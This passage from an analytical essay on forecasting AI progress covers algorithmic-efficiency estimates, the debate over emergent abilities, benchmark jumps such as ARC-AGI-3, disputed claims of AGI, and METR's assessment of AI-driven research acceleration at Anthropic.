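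Programmers may also have needed the later computers to find those ideas, since testing small changes takes a great many games.

### How fast AI's algorithms have improved

Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain in image recognition, on which Cotra relied, was well ahead of Moore's Law. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* quotes OpenAI's estimate that Moore's Law would have cut the cost only 11-fold in the same period. Other kinds of software have also improved steadily. In notes reprinted by Astral Codex Ten, Cotra says the time programs took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on the same hardware halved about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017. Across six other areas of computing, the halving time ranged from 13 to 36 months.

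Estimates for language models are higher and vary more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, starts from Ho and colleagues' finding that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, for a total gain of 22,000-fold. It also cites Whitfill's argument that this gain is about ten times too high, because the most efficient models also tended to be trained with the most compute. Gundlach and colleagues' own estimate depends on how much compute the developer has.

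| Estimate | Task and period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Images, 2012–2019 | 44-fold | 1.7 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Language, 2012–2023 | 22,000-fold | 2.5 times |
| Ho and colleagues, with Whitfill's correction | Language, 2012–2023 | about 2,200-fold | 2.0 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, little compute | Language, 2012–2023 | 76-fold | 1.5 times |
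| Gundlach and colleagues, compute of 2023 | Language, 2012–2023 | 3,360-fold | 2.1 times |

The yearly figures spread each total gain evenly over its period. For Ho and colleagues, this gives slightly less than the 2.8 times a year implied by an eight-month halving. Whitfill's correction removes nine-tenths of the total gain but lowers the yearly rate only from 2.5 to 2.0, because the gains compound over 11 years. Epoch AI's figure for 2020 to 2025 was about three times a year, while *The Closing Window* cites estimates as high as 60 times a year. Rates that far apart can't all measure the same thing. Some cover only the first stage of training, while others may include everything that makes a finished model more useful.

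### Many small improvements or a few large ones

Algorithmic progress is easier to extrapolate if it consists of many small improvements, because these average out. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether it does by *ablation*, which means removing one component of a system to see how much worse it gets. They started with a small transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same error rate. The components included the optimiser, which is the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters during training.

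Most of the changes saved less than half the compute, and some saved almost none. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but a small network with all the changes, including the transformer design, was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading type of language network before the transformer. Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers would therefore overstate the total.

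The researchers next checked whether the gains depend on scale. They defined a function *f* such that:

new method using *C* ÷ *f(C)* FLOP performs as well as old method using *C* FLOP

If an algorithmic improvement reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, it is worth as much to a student with one chip as to a large company. Experiments with LSTMs and transformers of several sizes found that the factor grew with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. At the amounts of compute that developers used in 2017, the estimated gain was about 77-fold.

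Extending these curves to 2023 gave them this breakdown:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total gain (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of data and parameters | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The second row, Chinchilla scaling, is a 2022 finding that developers should increase training data and parameters in equal proportion. On this evidence, two ideas accounted for 88% of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress is "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest", with rare design changes separated by long periods of refinement.

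That conclusion favours the breakthrough account, but it comes with an explanation for why the measured trend looked smooth. Developers' compute grew about fourfold a year, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with it, by about 63% a year. Over six years, that makes a further 19-fold gain from a design researchers already had. Even if nobody had discovered anything in that time, a plot of efficiency relative to an LSTM would have shown steady exponential progress, while a plot of the same models relative to a transformer would have shown none.

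In the trend formula, *A(t)* and *R* have to use the same base year. If a forecaster states the requirement in FLOP using 2020 methods, it already accounts for the transformer, so the part of the 22,000-fold gain that came from replacing LSTMs can't be counted again when predicting how fast the requirement will fall. Algorithms may still improve quickly relative to today's models, but the long historical record is weaker evidence for this than the full 22,000-fold gain makes it seem.

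The breakdown has several weaknesses. The largest networks in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 352-fold figure is an extrapolation over several orders of magnitude of compute. Few people have tried to make LSTMs work well at large scale, so better settings might narrow the gap. The researchers did not test the choice of training data, and their total is 6.5 times smaller than that of Ho and colleagues. Even if small improvements made up the whole difference, the two large ideas would account for about 72% of the progress.

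Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also finds that some methods help only at scale. It puts the transformer's gain at 10- to 50-fold at large scale, while multi-query attention, a later refinement, did not reduce training compute. It reports that scale-dependent methods brought little benefit, or even did harm, when researchers tried them with little compute. A researcher without much compute could therefore test the next important idea, see no improvement and drop it. This makes discovery depend on compute, as Shulman argued, and means that the idea needed for AGI might already be published and look useless.

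*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding about scale but offers another possible reason for it. Developers may have looked for methods that work best with a lot of compute because they knew they would soon have it. In that case, if compute stopped growing, researchers could turn to improvements that work at a fixed scale, and algorithmic progress might slow less than Gundlach and colleagues fear. The two explanations predict different effects from a slowdown in compute growth, which has not happened yet.

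### The change of pace in 2024

Astral Codex Ten finds only two sharp bends in the measured history of modern AI. Training compute began to grow much faster around 2010, at about the start of modern deep learning. Time horizons began to grow faster in 2024, when developers started training models to reason at length. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks, also began to rise faster around April 2024.

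The estimated bend falls in April, but OpenAI did not release o1, the first prominent reasoning model, until that autumn. The estimate could easily be off by several months because it is fitted to a few dozen uneven releases, and reasoning training remains the most likely cause. But the index alone doesn't identify the cause.

METR's time horizon was 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, as it had on average since 2019, it would have reached 32 minutes by then. By AI Impacts' method, o1 was therefore roughly two months ahead of the trend, and AI Impacts ignored any jump of less than ten years.

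The lead then grew. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a horizon of about 40 hours, 60 times o1's. That growth took 21 months instead of the three and a half years or so it would have taken at the old pace, which put AI about 20 months ahead of the old trend. However, METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, and some of the growth since October 2025 may come from AI helping with the research. Superconductors showed a similar change of pace after 1986, but it came with a jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier pace.

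Ho and Berg, whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, reach a similar result in terms of compute. They estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in training compute, though these models use much more computation whenever they answer. Training compute has recently grown 3.6 times a year, so developers would have needed about 1.8 years to reach the same increase by adding compute. A tenfold increase is one of the 12 orders of magnitude that Cotra's forecast had to cross.

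Astral Codex Ten concludes that the 2024 advance, reasoning training, was not the kind of insight Yudkowsky had predicted, which would make forecasts from compute useless. That is right if a breakthrough has to produce a leap or break existing trends. But reasoning training does qualify if a breakthrough is an idea that extra compute can't replace, as Chollet said of its effect on his puzzles. Compute trends in 2023 also did not indicate when it would come. People can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the 2024 advance was a breakthrough.

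The bend in the trend may understate how much reasoning training contributed. If the older training method was already yielding smaller gains, as the results of GPT-4.5 suggest, progress without reasoning training would have fallen below the old trend. The new method would then account for the growth needed to stay on that trend as well as the visible acceleration. This contribution can't be measured directly because nobody can observe how AI would have progressed without the method.

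## Whether steady growth in inputs gives steady growth in ability

Reasoning training was a new idea that changed the pace of progress gradually. Ability can also jump without a new idea, as when an AI system goes from failing at a job to doing it well while its developers add compute at the same rate as before. Because this can happen, a sudden advance is weak evidence of a discovery, and a smooth trend in compute doesn't guarantee that transformative AI will arrive gradually.

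### A task with fifty steps

Suppose a task has 50 steps, that every step must succeed, and that success at one step doesn't affect the others. If *p* is the chance of getting any one step right, then:

chance of finishing = *p*⁵⁰

If a task takes 50 steps and every step must be right, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task 0.5% of the time. A system that is right 99% of the time at each step finishes it about 61% of the time. Someone who tests them only on the whole task will find the first system useless and the second impressive.

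In the table, each row halves the error rate, as might happen if steady growth in compute kept reducing mistakes.

| Errors per step | Chance of finishing 50 steps | Longest task finished half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.001% | 3 steps |
| 10% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 5% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 2.5% | 28% | 27 steps |
| 1.25% | 53% | 55 steps |
| 0.6% | 73% | 111 steps |

The last column, a simple version of METR's time horizon, doubles with every row. The middle column stays near zero for two rows and then climbs quickly. Both columns measure the same improvement, so the horizon can double steadily while performance on any task of fixed length rises suddenly.

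The steps in a real task aren't independent. An agent that notices its own mistakes can fix them, which makes long tasks easier than the formula implies. An agent that misunderstands the instructions will fail however reliable each step is. But the general pattern holds whenever a job is worth little until all of it is done. Aeroplanes, for example, couldn't shorten an Atlantic crossing until they could fly the whole way.

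### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected published results in which language models' abilities seemed to jump. It called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't, and it plotted test scores against training compute. On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then their scores rose sharply. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much did far better.

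Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. That would be a serious problem for trend forecasts, since even a forecaster who knew future compute exactly couldn't predict what the resulting systems could do.

Results on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, also undermine the breakthrough account. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was at fault. Google's PaLM later succeeded with the same basic design and about eight times as much training compute, so more scale was enough without a change of method. On 14 other tasks, though, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters succeeded where larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models had failed, possibly because of better training data or design. The compute at which an ability appears therefore depends on the methods,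 as *R* does in the trend formula.

Wei and colleagues also noted that scoring could create a jump. If a test gives no credit for partly correct answers, small improvements may not raise the score until the whole answer is right. On six tasks, they found that small models got better at predicting the correct answer as model size increased, even while their scores stayed near chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete, since jumps also appeared on multiple-choice questions, which have no long answer to get partly right.

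Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the way answers were scored explained most of the jumps. Their model is the fifty-step formula with digits or words in place of steps. If the chance of getting one digit right rises smoothly with a language model's size, the chance of getting all five digits of an answer right rises much more sharply.

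"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored, using GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When an answer counted only if every digit was right, ability seemed to appear suddenly as the models grew. Scoring the same answers by the number of wrong digits showed steady improvement. On a much larger set of questions, the smaller models, which had seemed to score zero, did slightly better than chance. A model that answers correctly 0.1% of the time will usually score zero on a 100-question test.

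Next they examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Over 92% of the reported jumps appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full marks when a model gives the correct option the highest probability, however narrowly. For LaMDA, the jumps disappeared when the researchers switched to the *Brier score*, which measures how far the probabilities a model assigns are from the truth. They also produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

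The jumps still matter. Someone who needs a sum needs every digit to be right, so all-or-nothing scoring is often closer to what people want from a system than partial credit is. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, leaves open whether to call an ability emergent if it jumps on one measure and climbs smoothly on another. For forecasting, the smooth measure is more useful, because a forecaster who tracks errors per step can anticipate success on the fifty-step task, even though that success will look sudden.

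### Jumps that survive a smoother measure

Several later experiments found jumps that a change of scoring didn't remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same data. They compared test results with *training loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. On eight of the 12 sets of questions, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exams and mathematical word problems, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

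The threshold remained on the two exam sets when the researchers used continuous measures. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the score a model gets on four-option questions by giving every option the same probability. The researchers therefore attributed the early improvement to the models learning to guess evenly before they learned any answers.

Training loss falls very predictably with scale, so a forecaster who knew that an ability appears at a loss of 2.2 could estimate when it would arrive. But Du and colleagues found that threshold only by training models past it. They also warned that losses aren't comparable between models trained on different data, and that nobody can be sure whether there are further thresholds at larger scales.

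Chance also affects whether a model gains an ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their random seed, which determines the network's starting values and the order of its training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. The runs fell into two groups, those that handled the longer sums well and those that failed. As the researchers made the models larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error.

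They found something similar in a real language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They reset part of the network in 80 different ways, then continued training each copy on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up a tenth of the mixture, some copies of the smallest model scored near 0% on MMLU and others scored 25% or more. Copies of a model three times as large all scored around 25% or higher. Guessing gives 25%, so much of what the successful copies had learned was a modest ability, answering in the required format.

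Companies train their largest models once because each run costs so much. A jump in ability from one model to the next could therefore be partly luck, and a company that repeated the training might have seen the jump one model earlier or later. If Zhao and colleagues are right, a forecaster can still estimate the probability that a model of a given size will have an ability. This probability resembles a hazard rate, except that it depends on scale as well as time. But estimating it takes many training runs, which nobody can afford at the largest scale.

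*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a network when an ability appears. The study used Pythia, a family of small language models whose developers saved 154 copies of each during training. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability it gave to the right answer stayed close to zero for much of training, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, but models of the same size learned it at different times, and some small ones never did.

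The jump coincided with a change in *attention*, the mechanism by which a transformer selects which earlier words to use. When the researchers put the attention patterns from just after the jump into the copy of the model from just before it, they recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that the rest of the network could already do its part of the task.

The missing piece formed during ordinary training, without anyone having to discover it, and it formed sooner in a larger network. The result resembles a small version of the breakthrough account only in that the piece formed at a random time and the ability appeared at once. The experiment also concerned very simple tasks, and its largest model had 410 million parameters, less than 1/400 as many as GPT-3.

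Some of these jumps may be predictable. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a warning signal that appears about 84% of the way through the training time an ability takes to emerge. If the signal appears at step 8,430, the ability should emerge at about step 10,000. The pattern held across 80 training runs. In tests on three new set-ups, with the forecasting rule fixed in advance, the predicted ranges contained the true time in 24 of 25 cases. The signal also gave no false alarms in 18 runs where the researchers had deliberately prevented the ability from developing, though with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%.

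This would give a company some warning during a training run, but it wouldn't help anyone forecast years ahead, because the signal exists only once training is under way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of the theory, concludes that many reported jumps are partly explained by how tasks are scored and by mixtures of easy and hard tasks, but that some jumps are real. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are.

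### One benchmark and an average of many

The sharpest recent rise on a well-known test came in 2026. ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's puzzles, puts an AI agent into an unfamiliar game without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal. People solve essentially all of the games. The best AI score was 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March, and by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%. Over the same months, Epoch AI's capabilities index kept rising at about 15 points a year, or seven or eight points in half a year.

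Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a different *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the standard harness deletes a model's private reasoning after each move, so that models from different companies compete on equal terms. The other harness lets Astra keep its reasoning, and that change accounts for the entire 37-point gap between the two scores. The lower score is the right one to compare with March, though it may understate what Astra can do in practice.

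The choice of test matters as much. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous best model. The results for operating a computer come from Business Standard, and Sol's scores on the first two tests come from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. Forlini puts Astra's score on the standard harness at 66%, slightly above the foundation's figure.

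| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| ExploitBench (attacking software) | 78.5% | 100% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Artificial Analysis index at launch | 61 | 61 |

The last row comes from Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many results into one index, and Astra scored no better than Sol on it. A few days later, the firm released a new version of the index, on which Astra tied for first place.

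A combined index is smooth partly because it averages over jumps. Suppose an index is the plain average of 100 tests. If a different test goes from 0% to 100% each month, the index rises by one point a month in nearly a straight line, even though every ability in it arrived suddenly. Epoch AI's index uses a more complicated method, but the same thing can happen. As models reach the top of old tests, researchers add new ones on which models score near the bottom, so scores are usually rising on some test.

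An average across many tests doesn't show which ability has changed. If transformative AI depended on one missing ability, such as learning on the job, an index of 100 tests might barely move when a system acquired it. A steadily rising index is good evidence of steady overall progress, but poor evidence about any single ability that the breakthrough account says is missing.

Any success on a new test looks dramatic because scores start near zero. Test designers look for tasks that people find easy and current AI finds hard. Once a test becomes famous, developers also have a reason to aim at it. Live Science cites the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that companies rerun tests with slightly different prompts, software or compute until they get the highest score.

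The fifty-step formula gives a rough idea of how much compounding could contribute. The March and September scores happen to be close to its results for error rates of 10% and 1% per step. If errors halved every four months, about as fast as time horizons have recently been doubling, they would fall from 10% to 3.5% in six months, raising the success rate from 0.5% to about 17%. The comparison is only illustrative, because ARC-AGI-3 doesn't consist of 50 equal steps. But it suggests that steady improvement could turn a near-zero score into a respectable one within months, and that reaching 62.7% took more than steady improvement.

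Some of the rest may come from developers aiming at the test, and some from a real advance in learning unfamiliar tasks. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, favoured the second explanation and called the result a "meaningful step change", both in solving new environments and in how efficiently the model learned to do so. Chollet thought earlier models lacked this efficiency. Astra also came from OpenAI's largest training run by far, according to Forlini, so even a real advance in learning wouldn't necessarily mean OpenAI had made a conceptual discovery.

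### Whether arrival is a moment

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in one big moment as he had once predicted. Forlini reports that he still thought it reasonable to call Astra the first AGI. He expected that in a couple of years people would date AGI's creation to about the time of the release, possibly to Astra itself. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", then ending the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era".

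Constantin's headline, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), is firmer than Brockman's own words, and Business Standard points out that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. OpenAI once had a practical reason to decide exactly when AGI arrived, because the term had consequences under its agreement with Microsoft. Brockman said that this no longer applied and that AGI was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

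The ARC Prize Foundation, whose test Brockman had cited, disagreed with him. Kamradt wrote that Astra made meaningful progress but "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI because the games, unlike the real world, are closed and follow fixed rules.

Other critics spoke to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said he would be amazed if Astra matched every human cognitive ability. He expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra can't, a prediction people can test. He also noted that OpenAI has a financial interest in announcing AGI because doing so helps it raise money. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected that AGI has no definition stable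 enough for anyone to judge whether a system meets it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came close to agreeing with Johnson. Shortly before the launch, he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said that people at OpenAI talk more about a "continuous ramp", which would mean there is no moment of arrival to forecast.

But ability that grows continuously still crosses any given threshold on a particular date. AGI has no agreed date because people have chosen different thresholds. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived, because language models could do many things nobody had directly trained them to do. Under Walsh's standard, which covers all human cognitive abilities, it probably hasn't arrived. Astra also doesn't yet appear to meet the work-based definition in OpenAI's charter, since it scored 59.3%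 on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests automating whole workflows.

If an index rises by 15 points a year, two people whose thresholds for AGI differ by 30 points will expect it two years apart. The date also depends on the required reliability. In the fifty-step example, a system that finishes the task half the time can fail on about 1.4% of steps, while one that finishes 95% of the time can fail on only 0.1%. If the error rate halves every four months, the system meets the second standard 15 months after the first.

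Most forecasters who extend a trend avoid this problem by stating their threshold in advance, as the AI Futures Project did with its automated coder. Anyone can then check, at least roughly, whether the event happened by the stated date. A claim without a threshold, like Brockman's, is harder to check.

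## What changes when AI does the research

In their simplest form, both accounts assume that people do the research. An automated coder like the one the AI Futures Project forecasts would begin to change this, since AI that can replace a company's engineers can do much of its research.

If AI does the research, a company can get more research effort by running more chips, so discoveries may come faster as compute grows. The hazard rate of a breakthrough would then rise with compute, which forecasters already track, and this favours the trend account. But the trends come mostly from years when people did the research. If AI speeds up its own improvement enough, those trends will give dates that are too late, and forecasters can't correct the dates without knowing how strong the feedback is.

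### Labour, compute and harder ideas

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes how the two inputs to AI research depend on each other. Researchers, human or AI, think of ideas and write the code to test them, and compute runs the tests. Neither is much use alone, because an untested idea can't improve a model and the chips need experiments to run. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Adding a term for the growing difficulty of finding ideas gives:

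growth rate of *A* = *k* × *L*^0.55 × *E*^0.45 ÷ *A*^β

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, as in the trend formula. *L* is research labour, *E* is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and *k* is a constant. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.8, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 43% unless labour or compute rises to make up for it.

This formula can produce a smooth trend without help from AI. Suppose that each year the number of human researchers grows 11%, the rate Davidson used, and experiment compute grows fourfold. With β at 0.8, algorithms eventually improve at a steady rate of about 2.3 times a year, because rising effort just offsets rising difficulty. That is close to the measured rates for language models, so 0.8 is a reasonable value for an illustration. Compute accounts for more than nine-tenths of the growth.

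When AI does the research, the number of researchers depends on software efficiency, *A*. Doubling *A* lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The extra labour multiplies the growth rate by 1.46, but further improvements also become harder to find, which multiplies it by 0.57, so progress on a fixed stock of chips slows down. In general, growth sustains itself on fixed chips only if the exponent on labour is larger than β, which is 0.8 here. More efficient software might also reduce the compute each experiment needs. The exponents on labour and compute would then both count, and because they add up to 1, which is more than 0.8, progress would speed up without any new chips.

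Forecasters disagree about the exponent. Naam reports that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assume that doubling the researchers doubles their output. Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling effective research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. The table shows what each assumption implies if β is 0.8, chips are fixed, AI does all the research and the next doubling of efficiency takes eight months.

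| Effect of doubling research labour | Each later doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.46 times the progress (Greenblatt's formula) | 19% longer | 16 years |
| 2 times (Eth and Davidson) | 13% less time | 3.9 years |
| 2.6 times (Alan Chan and colleagues) | 33% less time | 2.0 years |

The last two columns aren't forecasts by the people named, who make their own assumptions about difficulty. In the two lower rows, the formula would fit an unlimited number of doublings into a few years. That is impossible, so some limit missing from the formula would have to stop the process. In the top row, the loop is too weak to sustain itself, but it still speeds up progress while companies keep adding chips, because AI labour then grows as fast as their computing power instead of 11% a year.

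### What METR found at Anthropic

Most of what the public knew about this feedback came from the companies themselves until November 2026, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data.

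According to the blog thezvi, which quotes METR's text at length, the team could see benchmark scores for unreleased models; records of algorithmic efficiency, compute and headcount; staff surveys; figures for spending on AI agents; and internal documents on research that AI had done by itself. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic refused a small number of requests for data it considered too sensitive.

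METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

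The number depends heavily on how one analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The 1.4 is arguably more relevant for forecasting when transformative AI will arrive, since part of Anthropic's gain could come from catching up with other companies.

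METR had not expected a large acceleration. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* ("AI development is advancing ever faster"), uncutnews.ch's German translation of much of METR's text, explains that ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute, so a marked acceleration would probably require some other input to grow remarkably fast. METR's staff still disagreed after seeing the evidence, although most of those on the project came to accept the estimate of about two.

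The estimate could be too high because AECI favours tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low if recent growth rates are still rising, or if the index misses some of the models' effect on real work. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would stop progress within 12 months. It wasn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

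Outsiders have to take METR's word for most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a sensible reason if METR is right about the danger, but the redactions also mean that anyone extrapolating a trend in AI research now lacks the best data on it.

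### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. If Anthropic is moving 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI the company would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

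It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. But Tadepalli's argument is about the compute researchers use for experiments, not training compute. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more compute to test their ideas. Once he allows for that, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. The formula shows roughly why, since doubling both labour and experiment compute doubles the pace of progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%.

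AI made the extra compute worth buying, but it still matters for the feedback loop whether a gain needs extra compute. A company can copy an AI researcher at little cost, but it has to buy chips for experiments or divert them from other uses. If nearly half of the gain needs extra chips, the loop can't run on better software alone, and it will go only about as fast as companies can expand their computing power.

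Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which The Indian Express describes as double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them little thought and a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the company. The formula also helps explain the difference, because if labour became 12 times as productive while experiment compute stayed the same, progress would be only 3.9 times as fast. To double the pace with labour alone, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive.

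METR had already complained about such surveys. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, and said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, though METR still considered the risk of catastrophe from them low.

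AI may also contribute more than any measured acceleration shows, because some of its work prevents a slowdown. Naam notes that Anthropic credits more powerful AI with maintaining the current pace. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI has to contribute something just to keep the trend steady, and that contribution doesn't show up as a change in slope.

### One step up or a steeper slope

Another possible reading of the same scores is that Anthropic's public models took one step up with Claude Mythos, a larger family of models than its earlier Opus line, and otherwise improved at the old rate. That step would fit the trend account, since companies expect larger models to be better. It also would not be a sign of feedback from AI doing the research.

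After one year, a one-time jump can look the same as a faster trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, gives the recent AECI trend as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before. A single jump of 14 points followed by growth at the old pace would also add 29 points in the first year. In the second year it would add only 15, while the faster trend would add another 29.

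thezvi grants that someone could defend the single-step reading from public models alone, but argues that the unreleased models rule it out. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October 2026. Including the newest ones raised the estimated acceleration from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model to METR's 1.9. If Mythos had been only a step, later models should have brought the estimate down.

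dprkay replotted METR's graph and preferred a mixture, with a jump at Mythos and then a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. This fits the data quite well, and he agrees that METR has answered the claim that there was only a jump. He also noticed that two of the unreleased models were just 1.6 or 1.7 points ahead of public models from the same dates, or about three weeks of progress. The case against a single step therefore depends on a handful of scores, and mostly on the latest ones, which nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce.

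The 2024 acceleration looked like a mixture too. In one analysis, Epoch AI found that separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models best fit three measures of ability. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A fourth measure showed no acceleration.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* uses that episode to explain Anthropic's numbers differently. It argues that the 2024 speedup was OpenAI's, whose models began improving about twice as fast. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, and then by about the same factor. The industry as a whole has therefore not doubled its pace twice. Each company may have had a single speedup from training models to reason on a large scale.

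This would make the METR result evidence for something close to the breakthrough account, in which one new method gives each company that masters it a lasting gain. This explanation fits METR's view that AI was not the main cause in late 2025 and the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. It explains the most recent models less well if their pace is still rising, as METR suspects, because a method Anthropic adopted a year ago should be producing a steady rate of progress by now. METR says it based its conclusions partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so Nostalgebraist may be arguing against a weaker case than the one METR saw.

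The two explanations also lead to different forecasts. Suppose a threshold is 60 points away on AECI. Reaching it takes about four years at the old rate and about two at 29 points a year. If the pace doubles again each year because AI keeps improving its own research, it takes about a year and a half. A forecaster can handle a single change in slope by redrawing the trend line, but needs a model of the feedback if the slope keeps changing.

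### What more agents can and can't do

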